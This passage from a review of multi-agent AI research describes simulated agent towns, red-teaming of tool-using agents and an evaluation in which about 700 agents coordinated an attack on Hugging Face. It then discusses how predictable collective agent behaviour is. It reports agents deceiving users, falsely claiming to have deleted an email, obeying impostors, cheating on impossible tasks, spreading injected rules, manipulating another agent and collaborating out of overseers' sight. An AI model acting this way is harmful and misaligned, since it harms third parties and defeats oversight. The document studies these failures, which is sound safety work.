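The Grok town died out after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but failed to do what they needed to survive, and all died within a week.

These counts are uncertain because the sources disagree. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, while the company's report gives 352, so the two totals either cover different events or come from different runs. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, put the Grok town's total at 180 in the headline, but the text of the same article in Fortune (2026) has the company's figure of 183.

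Agents running on Claude committed no crimes when grouped only with each other, but some did in the mixed town, alongside agents running on other models. Emergence AI's main conclusion from this is that safety belongs to the whole "ecosystem" and that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

This rests on very few violations. According to Akkil and colleagues, the two Claude-backed agents in the mixed town committed three in 8,168 actions. One agent was responsible for all three, a punch and two thefts. Its assigned role was to take the risks that other agents avoid. The role alone cannot explain the change, because the agent with that role in the all-Claude town committed no crimes. Chance could explain it, though. If all twelve Claude-backed agents in the two towns had been equally active and equally likely to offend, and the violations were independent, the two in the mixed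 town would have committed all three about once in 216 times. That would be fairly strong evidence against chance, but the violations may not be independent, because an agent that starts a quarrel may well offend again.

The change for Grok was larger and went the other way. Grok-backed agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and in 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained them. Grok also filled all ten roles in its own town but only three in the mixed one, and its own town was collapsing for most of its short run, so these differences may also have contributed. Akkil and colleagues also describe the same mixed population as a "high-violation majority", which contradicts their explanation for Grok and does not fit their own figures, in which two Gemini-backed agents committed 216 of the 237 violations.

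Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues raise the possibility that the population had developed some internal restraint. But according to the company's own report, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which is a simpler explanation.

The contrast between well-behaved and corrupted Claude agents also depends on which rules you count. The town prohibited deception as well as violence. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the record of credits and found 18 cases in the all-Claude town in which an agent falsely claimed to have no credits when begging for more. This was more verified deception than in any other town. In the mixed town they confirmed 12 deceptions, none by Claude-backed agents. By this measure, Claude agents behaved worse in the all-Claude town than in the mixed one, although they caution that the search missed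 some cases.

The agents' instructions made conflict likely. Every agent had a need for influence and was told that punching and intimidation were among the ways to satisfy it, but also that violence was a crime. The conflict mediator was told to create conflict, by physical confrontation if necessary. These instructions were the same in all five towns, so they cannot explain the differences between them, but they make the totals a poor guide to how often such agents would misbehave in ordinary work.

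Emergence AI ran each town several times and reports that the general pattern held, but it gives detailed figures for only one run of each and makes no causal claims about the models. The company sells agent systems and ends its report by calling for formally verified safety architectures, so it also has a commercial interest in the problem. A later study on the same platform tested the effects of changing a town's rules.

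The four single-model towns show that ten Gemini agents behave differently from ten Claude agents. They do not show how much of that difference comes from interaction and how much from individual tendencies, because no agent was run alone or among scripted neighbours. Only the mixed town provides evidence on whether neighbours change an agent's behaviour, and that evidence is a single reported run in which two agents committed most of the violations.

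### Six agents with real tools

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents real email accounts, file storage, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents worked in two separate groups. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, and two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

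Most of the failures occurred between a person and an agent. Agents obeyed strangers, handed over private emails and accepted an impostor as their owner. One disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret and claimed to have deleted an email that was still in the mailbox. These failures matter for security, but a single agent with one persistent visitor would have been enough to produce them.

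In fewer cases, agents affected one another. A researcher told two of the agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages with a comment and a further question. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for, and Flux set up a scheduled task to check for new messages indefinitely. The exchange required a second agent, but it was small, at under 7,000 tokens a day, and followed directly from the researcher's instruction.

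Three earlier attempts to start an endless loop had gone differently. In one, Ash checked its files for changes, found no further activity and stopped. In another, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the job was done. Ash did this alone, so interaction did not cause the waste. In the third, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code for comparison, but sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

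The idea for these tests came from a false alarm. The researchers had seen what looked like an endless exchange between agents, and the agents' owner had panicked and shut Flux down. It later emerged that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. People made this mistake while closely watching only a handful of agents, which suggests that the cause would be hard to identify in a larger system.

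In the clearest case of something harmful passing between agents, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added invented holidays with special rules. On one holiday, Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down, so it sent Flux a manipulative email. Ash also gave the link to another agent without being asked. Shapira and colleagues document how the rules were passed on, but they do not document a second agent obeying them.

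Contact between agents also helped. One of the Claude agents taught the other how to download research papers, and they worked through the differences between their machines until the method succeeded. Another time, one of them identified a researcher's request as manipulation, and the two agreed on a safety policy. When a researcher tried to use an agent to broadcast malicious instructions to others, the agent refused. Cutting all contact between agents would have prevented the nine-day exchange and the spread of the constitution, but also the warning about manipulation.

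Shapira and colleagues set out to show that failures can happen, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate how often they happen. They did not record every failed attempt, and several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. People initiated most of the agents' actions. Even when instructed to act independently, the agents usually asked for more guidance, and their tools for scheduling their own work often malfunctioned. The study therefore cannot show how a self-directed group behaves, or whether a larger one would be more or less stable. It also did not test the same agents on the same requests without other agents present.

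### Hundreds of agents in a real attack

The largest documented case occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, when agents that were supposed to work separately attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of how they acted together. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

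OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages. Activity peaked on 11 July. By that afternoon about 700 agents, nearly all those then using the board, had joined the attack, and around 60% of the messages and files concerned it.

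The agents divided up the work. During its active periods, one agent acting as a coordinator handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and other agents delegated parts of their own assignments. Of 30 agents METR examined at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. METR concludes that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone.

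That is strong evidence that interaction increased what the agents could do. It is less clear whether it also made them more willing to do it. The agents on the board were not a random sample of those OpenAI had launched. Many had received, by mistake, a task that was impossible to complete as intended, and were already looking for a way to cheat. Similar agents facing the same problem may have begun to behave in the same way before they read any messages.

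Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats as unsettled how strongly the misbehaviour spread between agents. Some agents justified continuing by saying that their peers were doing the same, which suggests that it did spread. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already misbehaving to some degree, and such an agent may have welcomed an excuse. This could also explain why there is no evidence so far of any agent trying to report or stop the others. OpenAI had switched off monitoring for these evaluations and used models with weaker refusals of cyber requests, so the numbers cannot be carried over to ordinary deployments.

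Training may have made the agents easier to recruit. Anderson reports that OpenAI considers an important factor to be training agents to work under a coordinating agent, which taught them to defer to other agents. If so, each agent was already willing to follow others, and the board put it in contact with agents it could follow.

METR's figures also have limits. Its records lack a small part of the communication, and the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, this removed nothing important to its conclusions.

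Anderson distinguishes two ways that agents come to fail together. Failures can spread from one agent to another, or they can spread through the environment, as when many agents read the same misleading page or work in the same faulty codebase. Isolating the agents from one another would block only the first. In the OpenAI evaluation, isolation would have prevented the joint projects and the division of labour, but many agents would still have had impossible tasks, and each would have looked for a way to cheat.

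## Can collective behaviour be predicted from the behaviour of single agents?

An agent given an impossible task may look for a way to cheat whether it is working alone or with other agents. If a group's behaviour follows from such individual tendencies and from how each agent reacts to the others, researchers might be able to predict what a thousand agents will do by testing one. Researchers who study human crowds can rarely run such tests because they can't put the same person in the same situation hundreds of times, as they easily could with a language model.

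Researchers first describe a situation to one agent and ask for its decision many times, to estimate how likely each decision is. They then vary the situation, for example by changing how many other agents have already acted, until they have the agent's whole response function. Next, they put this function into a mean-field theory, which predicts the population's behaviour by assuming that each agent responds to the average state around it. Finally, they compare the prediction with a full simulation in which a language model makes every decision.

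### A thousand agents and four posts

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) used this method to predict cascades. They simulated a social network of 1,000 agents that each decide whether to share a post. A few randomly chosen agents, the seeds, share it at the start. Whenever more of an agent's contacts have shared the post, the simulation prompts that agent for a decision. An agent that declines can still share the post later, but it cannot undo a share. The cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers.

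All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The prompt described the agent as a social-media user trying to maximise engagement, quoted the post, gave the number of accounts the agent follows that supported the post, and required a yes-or-no answer. The claims in the four posts were that migration must be limited, that it must be stopped, that the police should be defunded, and that everybody should have the right to own a gun.

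The response function *f*(*m*, *k*) is the probability that an agent, asked once, shares the post when *m* of its *k* contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini estimated it by asking the model 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k*. Agents in their networks had between 1 and 155 contacts, so this took about two million queries per post.

They compared three kinds of network. Two were random, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with five. The third averaged nearly six, but most of its agents had three to five contacts, while a few hubs had many times more.

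### From one decision to a cascade

An agent that ends up with *m* sharing contacts has had *m* chances to share the post. The probability that it took one of them is

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

With a 20% chance at each of three requests, for example, the agent shares with a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

Mean-field theory then replaces an agent's actual contacts with average ones. Suppose first that all agents have the same number of contacts, and let *q* be the probability that any given contact shares the post. That contact was either a seed, with probability *s*, or it responded to its own other contacts, each of which also shares with probability *q*. Both descriptions must give the same number, so

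*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*) *A*(*q*)

where *A*(*q*) is the average of *F* over the possible numbers of sharers among those *k* − 1 other contacts. If agents have different numbers of contacts, *A* becomes an average over all of them. An agent with 100 contacts then counts 100 times as much as an agent with one, because 100 times as many links lead to it. The theory assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely connected to one another.

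An invented case shows how a tipping point arises. Every agent has four contacts and shares with a probability of 10% if one of them ends up sharing, 90% if two do, and 100% if three or four do. Then *A*(*q*) = 0.3*q* + 2.1*q*² − 1.4*q*³. If 5% of agents are seeds, the cascade stops at about 11% of the population. With 8% it reaches about 31%, and with 8.1% it reaches everyone. Below the tipping point, close to 8.05%, the cascade stops at a solution of the equation with a low value of *q*. Above the tipping point, that solution does not exist.

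Baumann and Starnini define the tipping seed as the share of seeds at which a cascade reaches half of all agents. Their theory predicted the following values from the measured responses.

| Post | Random network, 2 contacts on average | Random network, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | none up to 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
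| The police should be defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

For each post and network, they then ran 100 full simulations at each of up to twelve seed levels. The cascades closely followed the predictions, including the predicted tipping points. Two posts, on limiting migration and on defunding the police, spread slightly earlier than predicted. This is odd because the simulated agents answered exactly the same questions as the single agent. Sampling error may explain part of the difference, since small errors in the measured response matter most near a tipping point.

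The general agreement is unsurprising for the same reason. If an agent has no memory and sees only the post, *m* and *k*, then *f*(*m*, *k*) describes it completely, and Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that they expected the match. Their finding that simpler measurements failed is more informative.

### Two in ten and twenty in a hundred

Baumann and Starnini's agents were much more likely to share a post when they saw 20 of their 100 contacts share it than when they saw 2 of 10 do so. The probability of sharing was between 0.20 and 0.94 in the first case, depending on the post, and at most 0.01 for any post in the second. Classic models of cascades often assume that people act once a fixed fraction of their contacts has acted, which would make the two cases equivalent.

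The agents do not start sharing at a fixed number of sharing contacts either. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share when about six or seven of them had shared, while an agent with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18.

To see how much this matters, Baumann and Starnini averaged the response curves over all the numbers of contacts that occur in a network, and gave every agent this average curve. On the network with hubs, this version predicted that cascades would take off from seeds of 1% or less, whereas the full response put the tipping points between 4% and 13%. The average gave each number of contacts equal weight, however few agents had it, so agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the population but 94% of the weight. Such well-connected agents respond to smaller fractions of sharing contacts, so the average curve made every agent respond much like a hub.

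For the post on guns, the average response instead underestimated the spread on the sparsest network. Most agents in that network have few contacts, and an agent that saw one of three contacts share the post shared it with a probability of 0.82. The average response put this probability at only 0.45, so it missed a cascade that grew from a seed of 1.6% of the agents to about 73%.

A better average only partly corrects the prediction. Across all posts and networks, predictions from the simple average missed the final size of the cascade by 14 percentage points. Weighting each number of contacts by the share of agents that have it reduced the error to 9 points, and weighting it by the share of links that lead to such agents reduced it to 7.6. Earlier studies had measured one response in a group where everyone sees everyone else. Baumann and Starnini imitated this by giving all agents the response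 of an agent with 155 contacts, and the prediction was usually worse still. Every cascade spread from the smallest seed when they applied this response by fraction, and hardly any spread when they applied it by number.

### Why the network alone cannot reveal the error

It would be convenient to measure a simple response and then correct the prediction with a factor calculated from the network. Baumann and Starnini show why this doesn't work. When the error is small, it is approximately

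error = sum over all *m* and *k* of *W*(*m*, *k*) × δ*F*(*m*, *k*)

δ*F* is the difference between the full response and the simplified one in a given situation. The weight *W* reflects how often the cascade puts agents in that situation and how many sharers one extra sharer eventually adds. If each extra sharer causes *c* further sharers on average, the total, counting the first, is 1 + *c* + *c*² + … = 1/(1 − *c*). This total is 2 when *c* is 0.5 and 10 when *c* is 0.9, and it grows without limit as *c* approaches 1, the cascade's tipping point.

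The network and the simplified response are enough to calculate *W*. But δ*F* is a property of the agents, and calculating it requires the detailed measurements that the shortcut was meant to avoid. Even its sign can change between posts, as the post on guns shows.

A single number for how strongly the agents' response depends on their contacts is not enough to predict collective behaviour. The four posts scored similarly on one such measure, from 0.13 to 0.15. Yet on the same networks, the prediction error per unit of this measure differed between posts by a factor of about two, because the deviations occurred in different situations and the cascade passed through only some of those situations.

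The network does affect how large the error can become. When every agent had seven contacts, averaging caused no error, since there was only one curve to average. When Baumann and Starnini moved links so that some agents had many more contacts than others, keeping the mean at seven, the error rose to between 17 and 30 percentage points. A platform that showed every agent the same number of contacts would be much easier to predict, because its operator would need only one response curve. Otherwise the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts, and the operator also has to measure responses for agents that may join later with more contacts than any current agent has.

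These results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts, tested on artificial networks. The agents had minimal personas and made only yes-or-no decisions.

### Agents that remember five encounters

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) had already applied a version of the method to agents with a short memory, to study how a group settles on a shared word. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Agents remember at most their last five encounters, and the prompt does not mention that they belong to a larger group.

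The work builds on a 2025 study by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. As Flint and colleagues describe it, that study showed that groups of language models can agree on a word through such encounters alone. It also found that a group can favour one word even if its agents individually have no preference between the two.

With two words and up to five remembered encounters, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. For each one, Flint and colleagues recorded the probability the model assigned to each word. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities, which made it practical to study groups of many thousands.

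The experiments covered four models, all older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and eleven pairs of words. Interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create a new one or reverse an existing one. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents on all four models had nearly identical tendencies, but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

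The word that an agent with no previous encounters prefers would therefore have been a poor guide to the group's behaviour. But the simulations consisted only of single agents' responses, so the information needed to predict the group was in how an agent responds after each possible series of encounters.

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of the smallest of four sizes settled on "African" in 63% of runs. This rose to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. A few early chance matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but they largely cancel out in a large one, which then follows its average tendency. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

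For very large groups, Flint and colleagues derived a mean-field equation. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + sum over all *i* and *j* of *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after it meets an agent with memory *j*. The first term counts agents whose memory changes, and the sum counts those that arrive at memory *k*. Full agreement on one word is a steady state if agents that remember only that word always repeat it.

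An agreement is stable if small disturbances to it die away. For some word pairs and models, only one of the two possible agreements was stable, so a large group had to end there. For others, both were stable, and the group's starting point determined which one it reached. A strong enough push from outside might then move it to the other. Large groups of Llama agents never agreed on "less" or "more" because, according to the equation, neither agreement was stable.

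Flint and colleagues compared the method's predictions in three cases with groups in which a language model generated every answer, using 20 or 50 runs for each group size, and the results were close. This is good evidence that the method can handle memory, at least when all agents are identical, meet at random and choose between two words. But the number of measurements needed grows quickly as agents remember more. Agents that remembered ten encounters instead of five could have about 1.4 million different memories.

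### Strategies written as code

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked the model for a complete strategy in advance instead of querying it in every situation. Their motivating example is a rate-limited service, much like the fare service, shared by assistants that cannot negotiate with one another.

Willis and colleagues collected 9,216 strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told the models to pursue the group's welfare in half of the strategies and their own welfare in the other half. The models first described each strategy in plain language and then turned it into a program. Developers can read and test such a program, and reject it before any agent uses it.

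The strategies covered three games of 20 rounds each. In a public goods game, players may pay into a pot that doubles and is then shared equally. In a collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the players contribute. In a common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much.

The strategies were programs, so Willis and colleagues could run each one against all 5,461 possible histories of the other players' choices in a four-player game of seven rounds. In the public goods game, GPT's collective strategies cooperated 67% of the time and its selfish ones 9%. Gemini's cooperated 39% and 14% of the time respectively, so the same instruction to care about the group produced quite different behaviour in the two models.

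They then simulated groups of up to 256 players with varying mixtures of collective and selfish strategies. In the public goods game, welfare in groups of Claude or GPT strategies collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%. Inspecting programs one by one would not reveal this threshold, because a program that cooperates as long as enough others do looks harmless, and whether enough others cooperate depends on the mixture.

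Small-group tests could also mislead. In the common resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four with any mixture, but in groups of 64, even purely collective groups scored only 50% on a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best.

In the last experiment, the mixture could change. Each of 512 simulated users had one of the three models and one of the two attitudes, and tended to copy users who earned more. The table shows the mixture after 2,000 rounds of copying.

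| Game | Welfare score, groups of 4 | Welfare score, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Part of the effect of group size comes from the rules of the game and has little to do with language models. In the public goods game, a player who contributes a dollar gets back 50 cents in a group of four but only about 3 cents in a group of 64, so contributing costs more in the larger group. Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk, not precise forecasts. Real users may stay with an assistant for reasons other than payoff, and real agents may abandon a strategy halfway through.

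### Language-model drivers on a ring road

The agents in these studies chose between two options. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) gave language models finer control by letting them adjust the speed of simulated cars. Twenty-two cars drove around a 230-metre ring, and the model GLM-4-Flash updated each car's target speed every half second. The set-up copies a 2008 experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, in which human drivers on such a ring produced stop-and-go waves even though nothing blocked the road.

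The language-model drivers produced similar waves. Their average speed was 5.44 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2.12. Cars that followed a standard rule-based driving model kept to 7.81 metres per second with almost no variation.

Qi and Guan then tested whether known causes of instability could produce the same effect. Random jolts to the rule-based cars' acceleration raised the standard deviation to only 0.16, and longer-lasting jolts raised it to 0.37. Varying the settings between cars or adding a half-second delay had almost no effect. With a second classical driving model, the standard deviation reached 0.035 at most. When they lowered the language model's sampling temperature to 0.1 to make its choices less random, the waves hardly weakened, with a standard deviation of 1.97.

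Qi and Guan attribute the waves instead to what they call sustained heterogeneity, meaning that drivers in nearly the same situation keep making different choices. In one instance, a car 5.2 metres behind the next one slowed down slightly, while a car 5.0 metres behind sped up. Such opposite choices occurred in about 18% of the half-second cycles in one run. In their account, these choices gradually use up the gaps between cars until one car brakes hard, and the braking travels backwards as a wave. The drivers regularly considered safety in their written reasoning, but this did not prevent the waves.

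It is less certain that this is a new kind of instability. Qi and Guan acknowledge that they did not test language-model drivers that all choose the same target speed. Their main test of delay also increased the minimum gap, which steadies traffic, but an extra run without that increase was also stable.

A more ordinary explanation is that the language model may react too strongly to gaps and speeds. In such an unstable system, a tiny disturbance can start a wave whose final size depends little on the size of the disturbance. That would fit the weak effect of temperature. The controls show that delay and noise do not destabilise cars with the rule-based response function, but the language model has a different response function. Measuring its average response and simulating cars that follow it exactly would help to separate the two explanations.

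The waves appeared only when enough of the cars had language-model drivers. When Qi and Guan mixed these drivers with rule-based cars, about five among 22 cars (23%) were enough to cause a jam. With fewer cars on the same ring, the share needed rose to about 50% for 18 cars and about 79% for 14. With ten cars, no share caused a jam. With five language-model drivers among 22 cars, traffic flowed in five runs and jammed in six, so near the threshold even a good model could predict only the probability of a jam.

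Qi and Guan also proposed a rough formula in which the critical share rises with the spare distance between cars and falls with the number of cars. They fitted it to the densest traffic. It agreed with the results for 18 and 10 cars, but for 14 cars it gave a critical share of about 110%, which would make a jam impossible. The traffic actually jammed at some share between 64% and 79%.

### Memory, learning, mixed models and messages

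Mean-field predictions based on the measured responses of single agents have succeeded for identical agents that make simple choices in situations a few numbers can describe. Most deployed agents differ from these in several ways.

Many agents keep notes for days or weeks. Flint and colleagues covered a memory of five encounters, but nobody could list every possible state of such notes. Memory also makes an agent's successive decisions depend on one another, and Baumann and Starnini point out that their formula for repeated chances doesn't hold in that case.

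None of the four studies measured agents whose response function changes as they learn. The programs in Willis and colleagues' study react to earlier rounds, and the simulated users switch between assistants, but each program stays the same. If agents learn from what happens in the group, a response function measured beforehand may be out of date by the time the group reaches a tipping point.

Extending the theory to mixed populations is a smaller step. Willis and colleagues simulated groups that combined strategies from three models, and Qi and Guan combined language models with rule-based cars, but neither study used a mean-field theory built from measured responses. Baumann and Starnini expect their theory to work for mixed populations if each model has its own response function. In an open system, however, the operator may not know which models are present or in what proportions.

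Free-form messages are probably the hardest feature to include. In Baumann and Starnini's study, agents saw only how many contacts had shared a post. Baumann and Starnini cite a finding by Laustsen and colleagues, in *Peer influence across heterogeneous AI models* (2026), that the arguments in a message can sway an agent more than the identity of its sender, so a response function based on counts would leave out an important influence. In the attack on Hugging Face, any message on the agents' board could have changed what an agent did after reading it.

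Baumann and Starnini propose adding such features one at a time until the prediction matches a full simulation. For example, the first addition could be a separate response for each persona, and the next a response that depends on an agent's history. The mismatch left at each stage would show how predictable that agent design is. A company could do this for agents it built, but the fare service could not, because it has access only to the assistants' requests.

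## What limits prediction in principle?

Some obstacles to prediction remain however much an operator knows about the individual agents. If the operator of the fare service could read every assistant's program and simulate the whole group, the operator would no longer have to guess how the assistants respond to a refusal. But the operator might still be unable to predict what the assistants will do next month, or whether they will ever overload the service.

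### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

A question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always tell. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

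Similar results hold for large groups of simple parts. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of infinitely many cells, each in one of a few states. At every step, all cells update at once by the same rule, which depends only on the states of nearby cells. Each cell therefore resembles a very simple agent that reacts to its neighbours. The automaton's limit set contains every pattern that can still occur after arbitrarily many steps. Kari (1994), in *Rice Theorem for the Limit-Sets of Cellular-Automata*, proved that all nontrivial properties of limit sets are undecidable, even for a single row of cells. A property is nontrivial if some limit sets have it and others do not. For example, if one of the states stands for "overloaded", no algorithm can determine for every rule whether three neighbouring cells can still be overloaded together in the long run.

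The proof relies on Kari's earlier result that no algorithm can always tell whether an automaton dies out, meaning that every starting pattern ends in the same uniform state. Guillon and Richard (2010), in *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata*, describe how to combine such an automaton with a second one and a store of hidden patterns. If the first automaton dies out, it destroys the hidden patterns before they can appear late in the run; otherwise, they can appear arbitrarily late. An algorithm that could decide what the combined limit set looks like could therefore also tell whether the first automaton dies out. Guillon and Richard extended the theorem to rows of cells with only two states, with one nontrivial exception, the property that every pattern remains possible forever. Delacourt (2021), in *Rice’s theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata*, proved the same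 for a version of the limit set intended to leave out atypical behaviour, so unusual starting patterns do not explain the result.

Averages are, in general, no easier to predict than patterns. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) studied an infinite grid of magnetic spins, each with the value 0 or 1, whose energy depends on neighbouring spins. They chose the interactions so that the grid's lowest-energy state records the steps of a cellular automaton, one after another down the grid. They then made the block of spins that carries each cell's value either all 0 or all 1, and large enough that these blocks fill most of the grid. The share of spins with the value 1 therefore depends almost entirely on how many of the automaton's cells are alive over its whole history, which is undecidable in general. Gu and colleagues conclude that some large-scale properties cannot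 be derived from the laws of the parts, which comes close to the strong claim about emergence.

All these systems are infinite, however. As Palessandro (2026) explains in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, a deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. Running it until the first repetition therefore shows whether a given event will ever happen. Thirty agents with two states each have about a billion joint states, which a computer can search, but a hundred agents with ten states each have 10¹⁰⁰, which is too many for any computer. Palessandro accepts that the search may be hopeless in practice, but this is a limit on computing resources, and a particular system may have a shortcut. Gu and colleagues reply to the same objection that physicists need concepts from infinite systems, such as phase transitions,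 to understand finite ones. This is a good reason to study infinite grids, but it does not make any property of a finite grid undecidable.

A system with few agents can still be infinite if its state can take any value on a continuous scale. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, studied a simple learning rule called the replicator dynamic. If *x*ᵢ is the share of strategy *i* in a population, then

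*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ × (payoff of strategy *i* − average payoff)

so strategies that do better than average spread. Andrade and colleagues proved that in some games these shares can imitate any computer, with their endless digits in the role of its memory. No algorithm can then decide, for every starting point, whether learning will ever reach a given set of states. This bears directly on bounds, because the set could be the states an operator wants to avoid. But their construction may need as many as 10¹⁷ strategies, though they think this figure is probably too high. They note that specific games may be free of the problem, and they leave open whether it arises when learning proceeds in separate steps, as it does in software.

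The undecidability theorems rule out a universal checker that could judge the long-run behaviour of any group of agents, but individual cases can still be easy to settle. A program that only prints one word clearly stops, and simple arithmetic shows whether the fare service recovers from a given burst. An operator who can choose the agents' rules can choose ones that are easy to check. For some restricted kinds of agent, an algorithm can check whether a property holds however many agents there are.

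Palessandro adds a difficulty for operators who have to decide what to monitor. He constructs two infinite systems with the same states, the same quantity to forecast and the same candidate variables. In one, the set of variables needed for the forecast keeps changing, but the whole schedule of changes can be computed in advance. In the other, deciding whether a given variable will ever matter is equivalent to the halting problem. Even in that system, an algorithm can compute which variables matter at any stated time, so an operator who asks only about the next month avoids the difficulty.

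### Systems that can only be run

A question can have a computable answer that takes too long to compute. Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with less effort than following every step. In *A New Kind of Science*, he argues that no method can always predict a universal system's outcome faster than the system reaches it. A universal system can simulate any other system, including such a method, so it would have to run faster than itself.

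Wolfram also believes that irreducible systems are common, which is much harder to establish. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, report that he based this belief on numerical experiments. They knew of a proof of irreducibility for only one of the 256 simplest automata, rule 110.

Irreducibility limits how many steps a forecast can skip, but a simulation can still give a warning if it runs those steps faster than the real system does. Simulation helps less with AI agents if every simulated decision requires a call to the same language model that the real agents use. Replacing those calls with measured response functions, like those used to predict cascades, can greatly reduce the computation needed.

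Israeli and Goldenfeld have a more general answer. The argument for irreducibility concerns exact forecasts, and people rarely need those. They took the 256 simplest automata, in which each cell has two states and reacts only to itself and its two immediate neighbours, and looked for coarse descriptions that evolve by rules of their own. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and gave each block a coarse value. If *f* is the original rule, *g* the coarse rule and *C* the conversion from cells to coarse values, the description works when every starting pattern *a* satisfies

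*C*(*f* applied *N* × *t* times to *a*) = *g* applied *t* times to *C*(*a*)

In other words, simulating every detail and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and simulating only the coarse values.

The cellular automaton Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but grouping its cells makes some of its behaviour predictable. A cell is on at the next step if it and both neighbours are on, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and counted a block as full only if all three cells were on. Every third step, a block is full only if it and both neighbouring blocks were full three steps earlier. At these intervals, new full blocks never form, and an isolated stretch of ten full blocks shrinks by two each time until it disappears after 15 steps. If "on" meant "overloaded", an operator who checked every third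 step could be sure that the number of fully overloaded blocks would never rise, even without being able to forecast most individual cells.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 automata and could not tell whether the other 16 had none or whether finding them required more computing power. A coarse rule can be as complicated as the original, so the 240 are not necessarily predictable. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. For rule 110, the only predictable description they found among the simplest automata tracks whether a block of five cells is 01010. The rule never produces that sequence, so it can appear only in the starting pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this forecast trivial, but it has the form that a safety guarantee needs, because it rules out a particular pattern at every later step, however complicated everything else becomes.

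Physics routinely relies on coarse descriptions. According to *Prediction* (2010), each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in the air of an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the room's temperature is still easy to forecast. However, some coarse quantities, such as the average in Gu and colleagues' grid, are undecidable. Researchers have to find out for each group of agents whether it has a coarse description that is as easy to predict as temperature.

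### Learning agents that never settle

If a forecast of a chaotic system starts with an error of *e*₀ and errors grow at rate *L*, the error after time *t* is about *e*₀e^(*Lt*) while it remains small. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance *E*, which happens at

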